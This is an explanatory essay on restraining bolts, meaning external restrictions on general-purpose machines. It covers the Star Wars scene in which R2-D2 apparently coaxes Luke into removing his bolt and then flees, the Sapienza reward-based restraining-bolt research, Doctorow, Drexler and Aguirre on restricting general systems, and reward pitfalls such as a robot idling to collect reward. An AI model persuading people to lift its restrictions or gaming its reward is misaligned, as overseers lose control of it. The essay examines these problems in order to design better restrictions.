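# Restraining bolts and the design of general-purpose machines that can be restricted

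## What a restraining bolt is and the problem it is meant to solve

A restraining bolt is a device attached to the outside of a capable artificial agent to limit what it does. The name comes from *Star Wars*, the film series George Lucas began in 1977, in which farmers, scrap dealers and gangsters attach small cylinders to their robots to make them obey. Computer scientists later borrowed it for a restriction on learning machines that a person can write without knowing how the machine works inside. People who want a restraining bolt usually want a machine that can do many kinds of work, and assurance that it will not use its abilities for certain purposes. A short scene in the first film shows why they may not be able to have both.

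### The device in *Star Wars*

Robots in the films are called droids, and most of them have owners. The official databank's entry *Restraining Bolt* describes a small cylindrical device that restricts a droid's actions when connected to its systems. Owners install it to make the droid behave as they want. They can also use a small hand-held "caller" to make the droid stop what it is doing and report to its master. Archivum's *restraining bolt*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia, lists three caller commands ("Come", "Halt" and "Orders"). It adds that droids generally cannot remove their own bolts, although one droid has occasionally removed another's. It also mentions a commando droid, ND-5, whose bolt forced him to carry out orders but did not stop him from objecting to them aloud.

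Someone who did not build a droid can still fit it with a restraining bolt. Fitting one takes no special authority and apparently little knowledge. In the published script of the 1977 film, *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*, scavengers called Jawas stun the repair droid R2-D2 and weld a disk-shaped bolt to his side before putting him up for sale. In a scene from *Return of the Jedi* (1983), reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania's *In Jabba the Hutt's Throne Room*, an overseer in a gangster's palace learns that the interpreter droid C-3PO is fluent in over six million forms of communication. The overseer says the droid might be useful and tells a guard to fit him with a bolt.

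Princess Leia, a rebel leader, has hidden stolen military plans in R2-D2's memory and ordered him to take a message to Obi-Wan Kenobi, a hermit in the same desert. R2-D2 is still on this errand when a farmer, Owen Lars, buys him and C-3PO from the Jawas. Owen's nephew, Luke Skywalker, is cleaning them and prising a scrap of metal out of R2-D2's neck joint when a hologram of the princess appears, repeating a single plea for help. Luke wants to see the rest. R2-D2 speaks only in beeps, so C-3PO translates his answers. R2-D2 first says the hologram is a malfunction, just old data, and then that it is a private message for Obi-Wan Kenobi. When Luke persists, R2-D2 says that the restraining bolt has short-circuited his recording system, and that he might be able to play the entire recording if Luke removed it.

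Luke thinks the droid is "too small to run away on me" and pries the bolt off with a bar. The image of the princess disappears at once. R2-D2 now claims not to know about any message. Luke's aunt calls him to dinner, and he tosses the bolt on the workbench. By the time he comes back, R2-D2 has left for the desert, and Luke does not dare follow until morning.

The official site's *R2-D2 Biography Gallery* (2015) describes this as a trick in which R2-D2 let Luke see a fragment of the message to get him to remove the bolt. The script is more ambiguous. The bolt taps into a droid's systems, so it could well have disrupted the playback, and R2-D2 is no longer wearing one when he plays the whole message at Obi-Wan's home. Luke could not tell whether R2-D2 was reporting a real fault or making an excuse.

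The scene raises two worries. A restriction may impair the machine, so that the owner gets less work from it, and a capable machine may talk someone into lifting the restriction. The worries are hard to separate here because the only evidence that the bolt did any damage came from the droid, which had the most to gain from its removal. Owners will keep faulty bolts in place if they dismiss every such complaint and lose droids if they believe them all.

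Luke weighed the risk of removing the bolt by considering the droid's size, but not its errand. He also had no routine for putting the bolt back. According to the user-written synopsis on IMDb, the bolt would have kept R2-D2 within the boundaries of the farm, and Luke forgot to put it back. In a later exchange, C-3PO begins to blame Luke for having removed it. The film-makers shot this exchange but cut it because the projected background behind the actors looked unconvincing, according to the University of Illinois Library.

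### A household robot and some vocabulary

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome adopted the databank's definition in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019). They asked how an authority could restrict a machine that learns by trial and error when the two observe different features of the same world. In their version, the machine learns from a score, and the bolt adds to that score whenever the machine's behavior follows rules the authority has written.

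One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The same robot, at a party in a private house, can illustrate the terms this kind of work relies on.

An *agent* is anything that observes its situation, acts, and then observes the resulting situation. The robot's situation, or *state*, consists of its own position and the locations of the drinks, snacks and guests. Its actions are moving, grasping an item and delivering it. Actions can fail, so a grasp might succeed 19 times in 20 and knock the glass over the other time. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step. Here, the robot receives a positive reward when it completes a delivery and zero otherwise.

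A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a tuple ⟨S, A, Tr, R⟩, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function Tr gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition from one state to another through an action.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The value of a policy ρ, starting from state s, is the sum of the rewards that the agent can expect under it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

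v^ρ(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on, and γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1. Suppose that a delivery gives a reward of 10 and that γ is 0.9. A delivery that takes three steps is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and one that takes six steps is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so the better policy is for the robot to go to the nearer guest.

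*Reinforcement learning* is the task of finding a good policy when the agent is given only the possible states and actions. A robot, for example, is not told how often a grasp fails or what earns a reward. It tries actions, observes the results, and increasingly chooses the actions that have led to more reward.

De Giacomo and colleagues explain that with only the delivery reward, this robot will just learn to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. It cannot tell individuals apart and has no memory of who received what. If the host then requires exactly one drink and one snack for every guest, and no alcohol for minors, the delivery reward does not reflect those requirements. The robot earns as much for giving wine to a nine-year-old as for giving it to her mother, and it earns more if the child is nearer to the table, because later rewards are discounted.

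Another difference is that the robot's reward depends on one step at a time, while the host's rule applies to a *trace*, the sequence of situations an agent passes through in one run. Handing a guest a plate of nuts is right the first time but wrong the second. The robot's state holds no record of the earlier plate, so it can be exactly the same both times, and a policy based only on the current state must then treat the two occasions alike. Part of the bolt's job in the Sapienza design is to keep the missing record.

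### Outside restriction, trained disposition, missing ability

The host could also keep wine from children by buying a robot whose gripper cannot hold a glass. No argument or mistake at the party could then lead it to serve wine to a child, but it could not serve adults either. Owen Lars proposes a similar remedy when he hears the name Obi-Wan. He tells Luke to have R2-D2's memory flushed the next day, which would erase the errand along with whatever else the droid remembers.

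The manufacturer could instead train the robot not to offer alcohol to children. The rule would then be part of the robot's policy, so nobody could pry it off like a bolt, but the host couldn't read it either. Adjusting it for a country with a different drinking age would require sending the robot back for more training.

C-3PO seems to be an example, since he calls Luke "our new master", tells R2-D2 to behave, and stays behind when R2-D2 leaves. But he also jumps out of hiding with a yell when Luke switches on a control box like the one the Jawas carried, so we can't tell from the script whether his character or a device kept him on the farm. Similarly, when someone has both trained and restricted a machine, its good conduct under the restriction is by itself poor evidence of what it would do without it.

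A restriction from outside can leave a machine's abilities and disposition unchanged. R2-D2 could cross a desert and had his errand the whole time he wore the bolt, and he leaves the same evening it comes off. This arrangement is attractive because the person who sets the limit need not have built the machine. She can read the rule, change it when the guests change, suspend it for an evening, or fit the same rule to another robot. But someone can also remove the limit, and the film's plot depends on the removal of R2-D2's bolt.

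Real designs do not always fit just one of these descriptions. The Sapienza bolt is a separate component with its own sensors and rules, and it can be used without rebuilding the robot. But it works by changing what the robot learns, so some of the restriction ends up inside the robot's policy. The word "external" fairly describes who writes the rule and where it is kept, but it would be misleading if it suggested that the way the robot chooses its actions is unchanged.

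### The dilemma

Owen Lars does not need an interpreter, and tells C-3PO so. The droid answers that he also has over thirty secondary functions and that his first job, programming binary load lifters, was very similar to work on the farm's moisture vaporators. He also speaks the local trade language. Owen buys him because he can do so many things. C-3PO is a *general-purpose machine*, one able to do many kinds of task, including some that its designer did not list.

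With R2-D2, the same breadth of ability works against the buyer. Owen wants both droids out on the south ridge in the morning, working on the condensers. A droid that can navigate the ridge can probably also leave to find Obi-Wan Kenobi, the hermit R2-D2 is looking for.

Varied work requires abilities that can also serve forbidden ends, so the designer wants to keep the abilities but prevent some of their uses. She can't do this by taking abilities away. To prevent a forbidden trace by removing actions, she must remove at least one action that occurs in it. If every action in the trace also occurs in work she wants, she loses some of that work whichever action she removes. The exception is when the machine can do the same job by another route, but then it may well reach the forbidden end by that route too. At the party, the robot uses the same actions to bring wine to the mother as to the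 daughter: move, grasp, move, deliver. The two traces differ in the age of the person who receives the wine, which isn't included in any list of the robot's abilities.

A useful restriction therefore has to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones by their circumstances, and its accuracy is limited by its information about them. If it relies on a camera to estimate ages, it will refuse drinks to some young-looking adults and allow them to some tall fifteen-year-olds. The host can require the estimated age to be further above the limit, which stops more of the teenagers but also turns away more of the adults. A more accurate camera would make this choice easier, but unless its estimates are perfect, she still has to decide which error she minds more.

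The rule is also harder to write for a more capable robot. A robot that can only carry a glass from the table to a guest can get wine to a child in only one way. If it can also refill a glass that someone has left standing, open the drinks cupboard, or ask a guest to pass something along, it has several ways, and a rule that mentions only serving will miss some of them. The host may have good reasons for wanting all of those abilities. She could also decide that one robot with so many of them is more than she wants to supervise, and buy a few simpler ones instead.

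## Choosing between one general machine and many limited ones

Instead of restricting one general robot, the host could buy a cart for drinks, another for snacks, and a device that collects empty glasses. Each would have fewer ways to misbehave. But she would lose a robot that can do all of these jobs and others she hasn't thought of, and the carts might need restrictions too.

### What a general machine offers

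In Isaac Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a roboticist, Dr. Gerrigel, explains why robots look like people by asking a policeman to imagine running a farm. A farmer could put positronic brains (the artificial brains of Asimov's robots) in the tractor, reaper, harrow, milker and car. Or he could keep ordinary machines and buy one robot to operate them all, at a fiftieth or a hundredth of the cost. The robot should have a human shape because the machines have controls made for human hands and feet.

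One robot saves money because it needs only one brain, while each intelligent machine would need its own at the same price. Gerrigel names only five machines, so the saving would be fivefold at most if brains were the whole cost. His larger figures require either a much longer list or some extra expense in fitting brains to farm equipment. One robot also can't milk the cows and drive the tractor at the same time, so a busy farmer may need several.

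Asimov's arithmetic suits hardware better than software. Once a developer has trained a program, copying it into another tractor costs almost nothing. Designing, training and testing each new program is still expensive, so a designer today should count designs rather than brains. Suppose a special-purpose machine costs 1 unit to design, and a general one costs 8 units plus 0.2 for each task someone prepares it for. For n tasks, the designer pays n units for special-purpose machines or 8 + 0.2n for the general one. The two options cost the same at ten tasks. Special-purpose machines cost less for five tasks (5 units against 9), and the general one costs less for twenty (12 against 20).

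Adding a task takes less work when the machine can reuse what it has learned from other tasks. A robot that can grip a wineglass without breaking it has already learned much of what it needs to handle a vase. The essayist Venkatesh Rao makes a version of this argument for humanoid robots, which could learn to move from the vast amount of existing film of people moving. But training on a new task may worsen the machine's performance on an old one, so the designer has to test the old tasks again.

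A general machine can also help in situations that nobody listed. Rao compares a hand with a fixed-size spanner. The spanner applies far more torque but fits only one size of nut, so it is useful only where someone has made sure the nuts are that size. A hand can twist and turn something almost anywhere. Factory owners can arrange the surroundings to suit a computer-controlled milling machine, which can be more complex than a cheap robot but useless outside its factory. A party host has much less control. A guest may drop a plate behind the sofa, and a robot that can reach, grasp and carry may be able to retrieve it even though the manufacturer never considered that situation.

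A general machine will often be worse at any single job than a machine built for that job. Geordie Rose, co-founder of the general-purpose robot company Sanctuary AI, concedes in *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots* that a special-purpose solution will always be better for a specific problem. He thinks buyers will choose general robots anyway, because they did so with computers. Early general-purpose processors were worse at each particular calculation than circuits designed for it, but people wanted computers that could do many things. When Rose was twelve, his father brought home a computer to run spreadsheets, and Rose used it to play a game called *Dungeons of Daggorath*.

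Rose's essay is better evidence that people would want a general robot than that anyone can build a good one. His company sells what he recommends, and he offers no measurements of how general robots perform. He acknowledges that the weak point of his analogy is that a processor works in a stable, engineered environment, whereas a general robot has to work in places that keep changing. He says earlier attempts to build a general robot failed for this reason. His company's prototypes could do physical work, but a human pilot drove them and supplied much of the general ability.

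The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building fully general AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he notes that some of the most capable AI systems do one kind of thing, such as recognizing speech, predicting scientific results or playing a game. He grants that their narrowness may leave them weak in unusual cases, and that many designs lie between the totally narrow and the fully general.

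A designer can compare the two by estimating how often unexpected jobs will arise. Suppose the host of the party lists 200 jobs in advance. Special machines complete 99 percent of them, or 198, and the general robot completes 95 percent, or 190. The special machines can do none of the unexpected jobs, while the general robot completes 60 percent, so it makes up its deficit of eight if there are at least fourteen unexpected jobs. This comparison treats all jobs as equally important, which they rarely are. A host might accept a few more failed snack deliveries from a robot that can deal with broken glass.

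### Why the rules have to be separable

Suppose a company runs 30 sites, including hotels, airport lounges, a school and a hospital, and wants machines for 20 tasks. The legal drinking age is 18 at some sites and 21 at others, and the school allows no alcohol. The hospital wants a robot that can open medicine cabinets for nurses, but the hotels would prefer that it never open one in a guest's bathroom. Some of these rules will change after the machines arrive, when a country amends its law or a site gets a new manager.

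If the company builds the rules into special-purpose machines, it may need a different machine for every task at every site, or 20 × 30 = 600 designs. If it builds one general machine and attaches the rules from outside, it needs one design and 30 sets of rules. Two intermediate options help to show where the saving comes from.

| Design | Machines to design | Sets of rules kept outside | Combinations of task and site to check |
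|---|---|---|---|
| Special machines, rules built in | up to 600 | none | 600 |
| Special machines, rules attached | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| General machine, rules built in | up to 30 | none | 600 |
| General machine, rules attached | 1 | 30 | 600 |

The company needs at most 600 designs. If local rules affect only five of the tasks, it can use the same machine everywhere for the other fifteen, and it needs 15 + 5 × 30 = 165 designs. Most of the reduction comes from attaching the rules from outside, which takes the company from 600 designs to 20 without building a general machine. A manufacturer of limited machines can therefore achieve much the same reduction.

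The number of combinations to check does not fall in any row. A rule set that works well when the robot serves drinks may cause problems when it clears tables, for instance by forbidding it to carry a half-full wineglass past a child. The company can reduce the checking where it knows that a rule does not affect a task, but someone has to establish that first.

The advantage of separate rules is clearest when the rules change. If a country with ten of the sites raises its drinking age, the company edits ten sets of rules and checks the tasks that involve alcohol. With built-in rules, it has to modify the drinks machines for those ten sites and any other machine that might hand someone a drink.

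One set of rules can only cover all 20 tasks if it refers to things the tasks have in common, such as minors and alcohol. A rule about the robot's elbow angle would need rewriting for each task. This is one reason De Giacomo and colleagues at Sapienza gave the bolt its own description of the world. They call the benefit *separation of concerns*. The agent's builders choose the features it needs for its movements, and the rule writers choose the features the rules need.

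They expect this separation to let designers reuse both parts, since one agent can learn from different bolts and one bolt can serve different agents. They tried one bolt with two agents in the video game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball to remove bricks. One agent could only slide the paddle, and the other could also shoot bricks. Both learned to clear the columns from left to right, but with different policies.

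The separation also allows simpler agents. A serving robot does not need sensors and software for recognizing ages if the bolt has them. The whole system may be no simpler, but a site that serves no alcohol can leave out this equipment.

De Giacomo and colleagues tested generality most directly in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. They took an agent from an earlier experiment, where it had moved around a grid and visited colored cells in a required order, and gave it ten tasks in the new game. The agent represented its own state in the same way, but they changed its actions, the facts available to the bolt, and the component that tracked progress through each task. They report that a general-purpose agent could learn several tasks with only the information it received from its bolt.

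They published no figures for this test, so readers can't tell how long the agent took, how often it succeeded, or whether learning one task helped it with the next. The bolt also had the unusual role of supplying the agent's work, whereas the bolt at the party restricts work the robot already has. The test therefore supports the claim that one agent can take instructions from many bolts, but it provides little evidence about whether a bolt can hold back an agent that has strong reasons to do something else.

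In the Sapienza design, the agent learns a new policy for each bolt, so the "one machine" in the table would be one design that the company trains 30 times. Training took about a minute in a simulated party with two guests and four deliveries. A company with 20 tasks and real buildings should expect training to take much longer, and would want to know how much longer before relying on the table.

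### Doctorow's general-purpose computer

The computer is another general-purpose machine that people have tried for decades to restrict. The science fiction writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk at a hacker conference, that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones someone dislikes. He was mainly discussing attempts to stop people from copying music, films and software.

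Doctorow explains the difficulty by comparing cars with wheels. A legislature that thinks hands-free phones are dangerous can ban them from cars, and the cars will still be cars. But it can't stop bank robbers from driving away by requiring a wheel that works for everyone except them. Doctorow thinks a computer is more like the wheel, but lawmakers tend to think of it as a car with programs as its features, so they expect to be able to remove a program as easily as a phone.

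A processor has a fairly small set of instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from one place to another, and jumping to a different point in the program. A spreadsheet and a program for copying films are different arrangements of the same instructions. Removing the copy instruction would disable both, so the designer faces the same problem as with the party robot's actions.

The designer could try to inspect programs before they run. But the logician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a particular property, unless all programs have it or none do. An inspector therefore has to let through some unwanted programs or refuse some harmless ones. Makers of game consoles generally choose to refuse some harmless ones, and let the console run only programs they have approved. This can keep out unwanted programs,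 but the owner also loses every useful program that the maker hasn't approved.

Doctorow objects to calling such a console an appliance, as though it were a simpler machine. He describes it as a fully functional computer with added software that stops its owner from using all of it. In one of his examples, Sony put hidden software on six million audio CDs. The software installed itself on customers' computers, interrupted attempts to read the music files, and concealed its presence.

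This software resembles a restraining bolt. Doctorow objects to it partly because outsiders impose it on a computer against its owner's wishes, often without her knowledge. The host at the party is restricting her own robot, but a manufacturer could use the same attachment to stop her from, say, having another company repair it. A designer who makes a machine easy to restrict should consider who else will restrict it.

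Doctorow's account of early copy protection is also a warning, because the restrictions mostly made the software less useful to people who followed the rules. Software companies sold floppy disks with deliberate defects, or required customers to plug in a device or look something up in a bulky manual before the program would run. People who had paid for the software found that their backups didn't work and that the device took up a scarce port. Skilled programmers removed the checks and shared the altered versions, so people who hadn't paid avoided the inconvenience.

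A bolt that can watch a robot and stop its hand at the medicine cabinet door has one advantage over these schemes: it doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever open the cabinet. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the bolt checks only the current run, not every run the program could produce. But the bolt must recognize a forbidden act in time to stop it. A hand on a cabinet door is fairly easy to recognize, but a computer copying a film illegally may behave exactly as it would when making a permitted backup.

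In a later talk, *The war on general purpose computers is the war on science*, Doctorow (2018) predicted that every policy problem would eventually involve a computer, as cars, aircraft and pacemakers become computers in different casings. If he is right, demands to restrict the same kind of machine will accumulate, with schools, hospitals and film studios each wanting something different from it.

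### Services in place of an agent

A designer may be able to get general ability without building a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed *comprehensive AI services*. He observed that developers build AI systems to perform tasks, and that they can increasingly automate the development work too. He expects this to lead to a collection of services that together can do anything a general agent could. When people need something new, they use a service that develops services. Agents would be one kind of product, and nobody would need a single agent that does everything.

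Drexler gives language translation as an example of a service that could become far better than any human translator and still be safe. A translation system has a bounded task and can finish each document without pursuing any further plan. He argues that developers can restrict the resources and information that pass between services and have competing services check each other's work. A droid like R2-D2, who continued his errand after changing owners, would not obviously fit this arrangement.

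The general ability still has to be somewhere, and in Drexler's proposal much of it is in the service that develops the others. If a customer asks for a service that opens locks, someone must decide whether he is a locksmith. The designer has moved the restriction from the robot to the approval of new services. This may well be a better place for it, because people can take days to consider a request, while a restraining bolt may have a fraction of a second to stop a robot's hand.

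Combinations of limited machines are harder to control. Suppose one service finds chemical recipes, another buys ingredients and a third arranges deliveries. Each may follow its own rules while a customer uses all three to make a poison. The sequence of steps is forbidden, but no service observes all of it. Someone would have to keep a record across the services and apply a rule to it, much as the Sapienza bolt keeps a record of who has had a drink.

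Drexler says that his approach reduces the difficulties of controlling general AI without solving them, and that the services could help malicious people or make it easier to build a dangerous general agent. His approach gives the designer more places to put restrictions, but she still has to decide what they should forbid.

### Giving up one of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (the breadth of what a system can do) and high intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He wants governments to prevent developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most able humans. He wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI instead.

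The least worrying tools have only one of the properties to a high degree. Aguirre's examples are an auction-bidding bot, which acts on its own but only bids; a small language model, which can discuss almost anything but not very well; and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he thinks managing them will take considerable effort.

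The designer's gain depends on which property she gives up. AlphaGo, which only plays Go, comes closest to escaping the dilemma, because nothing that can happen on a Go board is something a player could want to forbid. If she gives up intelligence, the machine can do less harm on purpose but will make more mistakes. For example, a serving robot that is bad at judging ages is no safer for children.

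If she gives up the machine's autonomy, she has a clever adviser that takes no action itself. The restriction then has to apply to the people who act on its advice. Aguirre warns that someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal, but a sufficiently capable tool could do the chemists' work with no persuasion needed. If the robot at the party had no autonomy, the host would have to steer it herself, which would leave her little time for her guests.

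Aguirre also suggests combining limited components into a highly general and highly capable system. People would supervise the connections, and no component would come close to general intelligence on its own. This has the same problem as Drexler's services, because the forbidden use may appear only when the components are combined. In the chapter published by Keep The Future Human, Aguirre responds by demanding a guarantee wherever a system acts autonomously, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

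The best reason would be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down. Aguirre says that people can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hopes AI will help them prove more. He suggests that such proofs could cover wrappers, which are programs that surround an AI system. A wrapper that limits what the system can do is a restraining bolt. His proposal therefore reduces the number of machines that need restraining bolts, and requires very good ones for the machines that still do.

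He acknowledges that some medical advances would arrive later without fully general AI, and he considers this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is acceptable because people could still build the more powerful systems once they knew how to do it safely.

### Specialized models

A company that doesn't want to wait for either of these programs may buy small models that each do one job. It should first check whether they are really limited. Many products that answer questions about insurance or help with homework run on a general language model with instructions to keep to the subject. These are appliances in Doctorow's sense, and a customer who gets past the instructions can use the general model.

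A model that really can do only one thing needs fewer rules, but it still needs some about how it does that thing. The drinks cart can't open a medicine cabinet or climb the stairs to the bedrooms, so the host doesn't have to forbid either. She still has to tell it not to serve wine to children, because serving wine is its job.

Using many limited machines can also make some rules harder to enforce. Suppose the host doesn't want guests to get their car keys back after three drinks. A general robot that serves the drinks and fetches the keys can keep count. If she has one machine for drinks and another for keys, the machines have to share a record of who drank what and identify each guest the same way.

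Broad knowledge can be useful even for a narrow task. Drexler argues that a translation system can benefit from extensive knowledge of the world, and that developers can limit its task without limiting its knowledge. For example, a system that translates medical reports will do better if it knows some medicine. A developer who follows this advice may build a specialized service that contains much of the knowledge she would worry about in a general one.

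### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A developer could try to build a language model that lacks certain knowledge, such as how to make nerve agents. She can search the training texts for instructions for making them and delete those before training, or she can train the model on everything and then adjust it until it can no longer produce the instructions.

If this works, there is no bolt for anyone to remove. That matters most when a developer publishes a model for others to run and modify, because users can strip most safety measures from an open model, as Aguirre points out in a chapter for Keep The Future Human. To undo this restriction, they would have to obtain the missing material and train the model on it. However, the developer has to be sure that the material is missing, because a model that has only learned to avoid a subject may still contain what it was trained on.

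Deleting dangerous knowledge from a machine would harm permitted work, because dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. A pharmacist has to know which dose of a drug is lethal in order to stay well below it, and a chemist may use closely related facts to make a pesticide or a poison. Deletion therefore suits specialized material that hardly anyone needs for a good purpose, but is a very poor fit for general chemistry.

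A capable model may also recover the removed knowledge. A user can give it the missing material, or it may find that material with a search tool. It might also work out some of the steps from the chemistry it still has. The better it is at reasoning from general principles, the more of those principles the developer would have to remove to prevent this recovery, and the less useful the model would become.

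Removal also applies to every user. A hospital's toxicology department needs information that a school does not, so a developer who wants to serve both has to keep two versions of the model. With five such subjects, she might need up to 2⁵ = 32 versions. Removal is attractive for material that no customer should have, because one version is enough. For other material, it is probably cheaper to keep one complete model and write rules about who may use which parts.

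## Writing the rules and teaching them through extra reward

The host can tell a waiter not to serve wine to children, but for a robot, she has to write the rule in a form a computer can check. The robot also needs an incentive to follow the rule, because its delivery reward is the same whoever drinks the wine. De Giacomo and colleagues write rules in a logical language for describing events over time and give the robot extra reward for following them.

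### Two descriptions of one room

The robot's state, s, records its own position and where the drinks, snacks and people are. The bolt has separate sensors, and a *labelling function* turns their readings into a list of true-or-false facts about the same room, such as whether the person who has just received a glass is a minor. At a real party, this function might use a face-recognition service to identify guests and estimate their ages. Logicians call the facts *fluents* because they can change over time, and ℓ stands for the combination that holds at a given moment.

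When the robot hands a glass to a girl by the window, its own sensors register an empty gripper at a certain position, while the bolt's sensors register that a nine-year-old has received a drink. In De Giacomo and colleagues' approach, no one has to write down how the two descriptions correspond, such as which position is the nine-year-old's. The robot's actions change the room, both sets of sensors register the change, and the robot gradually learns which actions bring extra reward.

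The bolt also contains no model of how the robot works or what its actions do. The person who sets it up only needs to know roughly how large the robot's ordinary rewards are, so that she can make the extra rewards large enough to affect its behavior.

### Writing a rule

The language is LTLf, short for linear temporal logic on finite traces. A formula combines facts with the usual logical symbols (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "implies") and with two operators about time:

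- ○φ ("next φ") is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

Two abbreviations make formulas easier to read. ◇φ ("eventually φ") means that φ is true now or later, and □φ ("always φ") means that φ is true from now until the end of the trace. The host's rule for one guest could then be:

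◇drink ∧ ◇snack ∧ □(drink → ¬○◇drink) ∧ □(snack → ¬○◇snack) ∧ □(minor → ¬alcohol)

Here *drink* is true at a step when the guest has just received a drink, and *alcohol* is true when that drink is alcoholic. The guest must eventually get a drink and a snack, but never a second of either. If the guest is a minor, *alcohol* must never be true. A host who also wants the guest to eat before drinking can add ¬drink U snack.

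De Giacomo and colleagues also allow a richer language, LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces), which adds patterns for sequences of steps. It can express some rules that LTLf can't, for instance that the total number of drinks must be even.

The host still has to choose her facts carefully. If a mother passes her wine to her daughter, the trace satisfies the formula. To forbid this, the host needs another fact, such as "a minor is holding wine", and a sensor that can detect it.

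### Turning the rule into an automaton

The bolt can check the formula against the whole evening without storing everything that has happened, because a program can convert any LTLf or LDLf formula into a *deterministic finite automaton*. The automaton is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them according to the facts it reads at each step. The trace satisfies the formula if and only if the automaton finishes in an *accepting* state.

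For one guest, and with at most one delivery per step, five states are enough:

| Current state | After a permitted drink | After a snack | After alcohol for a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Drink only | Snack only | Failed |
| Drink only | Failed | Drink and snack | Failed |
| Snack only | Drink and snack | Failed | Failed |
| Drink and snack | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

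The automaton stays in its current state when a step has no delivery. "Drink and snack" is the accepting state. That state and the three above it are live, which means the robot can still satisfy the rule from them. The automaton can never leave "Failed". The labelling function supplies the guest's age at the moment of delivery, so the automaton needs no state for it.

Each guest multiplies the number of live states by four. Two guests give 4 × 4 = 16 live states, and ten give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. If the host writes a single rule for everyone, one more state can represent failure for the whole party.

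The robot has to learn what to do in combinations of these states and its own. Suppose the room is a 5 × 5 grid and the robot can carry one of four kinds of item or nothing. It then has at most 25 × 5 = 125 states of its own, and the combined total is at most 2,000 with two guests and about 131 million with ten. In an evening with ten guests and no mistakes, only 21 of the million live combinations occur, so a robot that has settled on a serving order can ignore most of them. But it has to explore to find a good order, and it will reach many combinations that it may never see again.

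Other rules can require much larger automata. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For n = 5, that is already about 4.3 billion states. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore think it is virtually impossible for a designer to invent the necessary states by hand, except in very simple cases.

### Extra input and extra reward

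Formally, a bolt is a pair ⟨L, {(φᵢ, rᵢ)}⟩, where L is the set of possible combinations of facts, each φᵢ is a formula, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. At every step, the robot acts and the room changes. The labelling function then produces the new facts, and each automaton moves from state qᵢ to a new state q′ᵢ. The robot receives its own new state s′, the automaton states, and a reward, but never the facts themselves.

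With m rules, the robot learns over the enlarged state space

Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S

where Qᵢ is the set of states of the automaton for rule i. Its reward for taking action a is

R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over every i with q′ᵢ in Fᵢ

where q stands for all the automaton states together, R is the robot's original reward, and Fᵢ is the set of accepting states for rule i.

Suppose a delivery earns 10 and satisfying the party rule earns 100. Everyone has been served except the nine-year-old. If the robot gives her juice, the automaton reaches its accepting state and the robot receives 10 + 100 = 110. If it gives her wine, the automaton fails and the robot receives only 10. The robot can't perceive her age, but after enough attempts it learns that delivering wine to her position earns less.

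The robot needs the extra input as well as the extra reward, because the input provides a record of past deliveries, which the robot's own state does not include. With this record, the robot can learn to give a guest one plate of nuts and withhold the next.

The timing of the reward also matters. As the formula stands, the robot receives the extra reward at every step when an automaton is in an accepting state, so it could finish serving and then collect 100 per step by standing still. De Giacomo and colleagues let the rule's author use a fact called *Done*, which becomes true when the episode (one complete run of the task) is over, so that the reward arrives only once. A rule that only forbids something has a similar problem. "Never serve alcohol to a minor" is already satisfied when the party begins, and a robot that earns reward for every step without a violation has an incentive to prolong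 the party. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalize violations instead.

The main theorem concerns how much the robot has to remember. In principle, the best policy might depend on everything that the robot has observed during the evening:

(Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S)* → A

The asterisk means a sequence of any length. De Giacomo and colleagues claim that the robot can do equally well with a policy that depends only on the current step:

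Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S → A

They claim that learning with a bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning over the Markov decision process ⟨Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S, A, Tr″, R″⟩, where Tr″ is the transition function for the enlarged states. An optimal policy for this process is then optimal for the original problem, so a designer can look for it with a standard learning algorithm.

### The experiments

De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents in simulation with an algorithm called n-step Sarsa. The algorithm estimates the reward to come for each state and action, and corrects the estimate using the rewards from the next n steps. They set n to 100 and the discount factor to 0.999, and had the agent explore at random one time in five. An episode ended when the agent satisfied the rule, could no longer satisfy it, or reached its limit on actions.

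The agent in *Breakout* observed the position of its paddle and the position and direction of the ball. It received reward for hitting bricks. The bolt could detect which bricks remained, so it could check the left-to-right order.

*Sapientino* is a children's game in which a small robot moves around a 5 × 7 grid and beeps to mark a visit to a cell. Twenty-one of the cells are colored, three in each of seven colors. The agent could sense only its position and heading, while the bolt could detect the color of the cell and whether the agent had just beeped. One rule required the agent to visit two cells of each color, with the colors in a fixed order, and a harder rule required all three.

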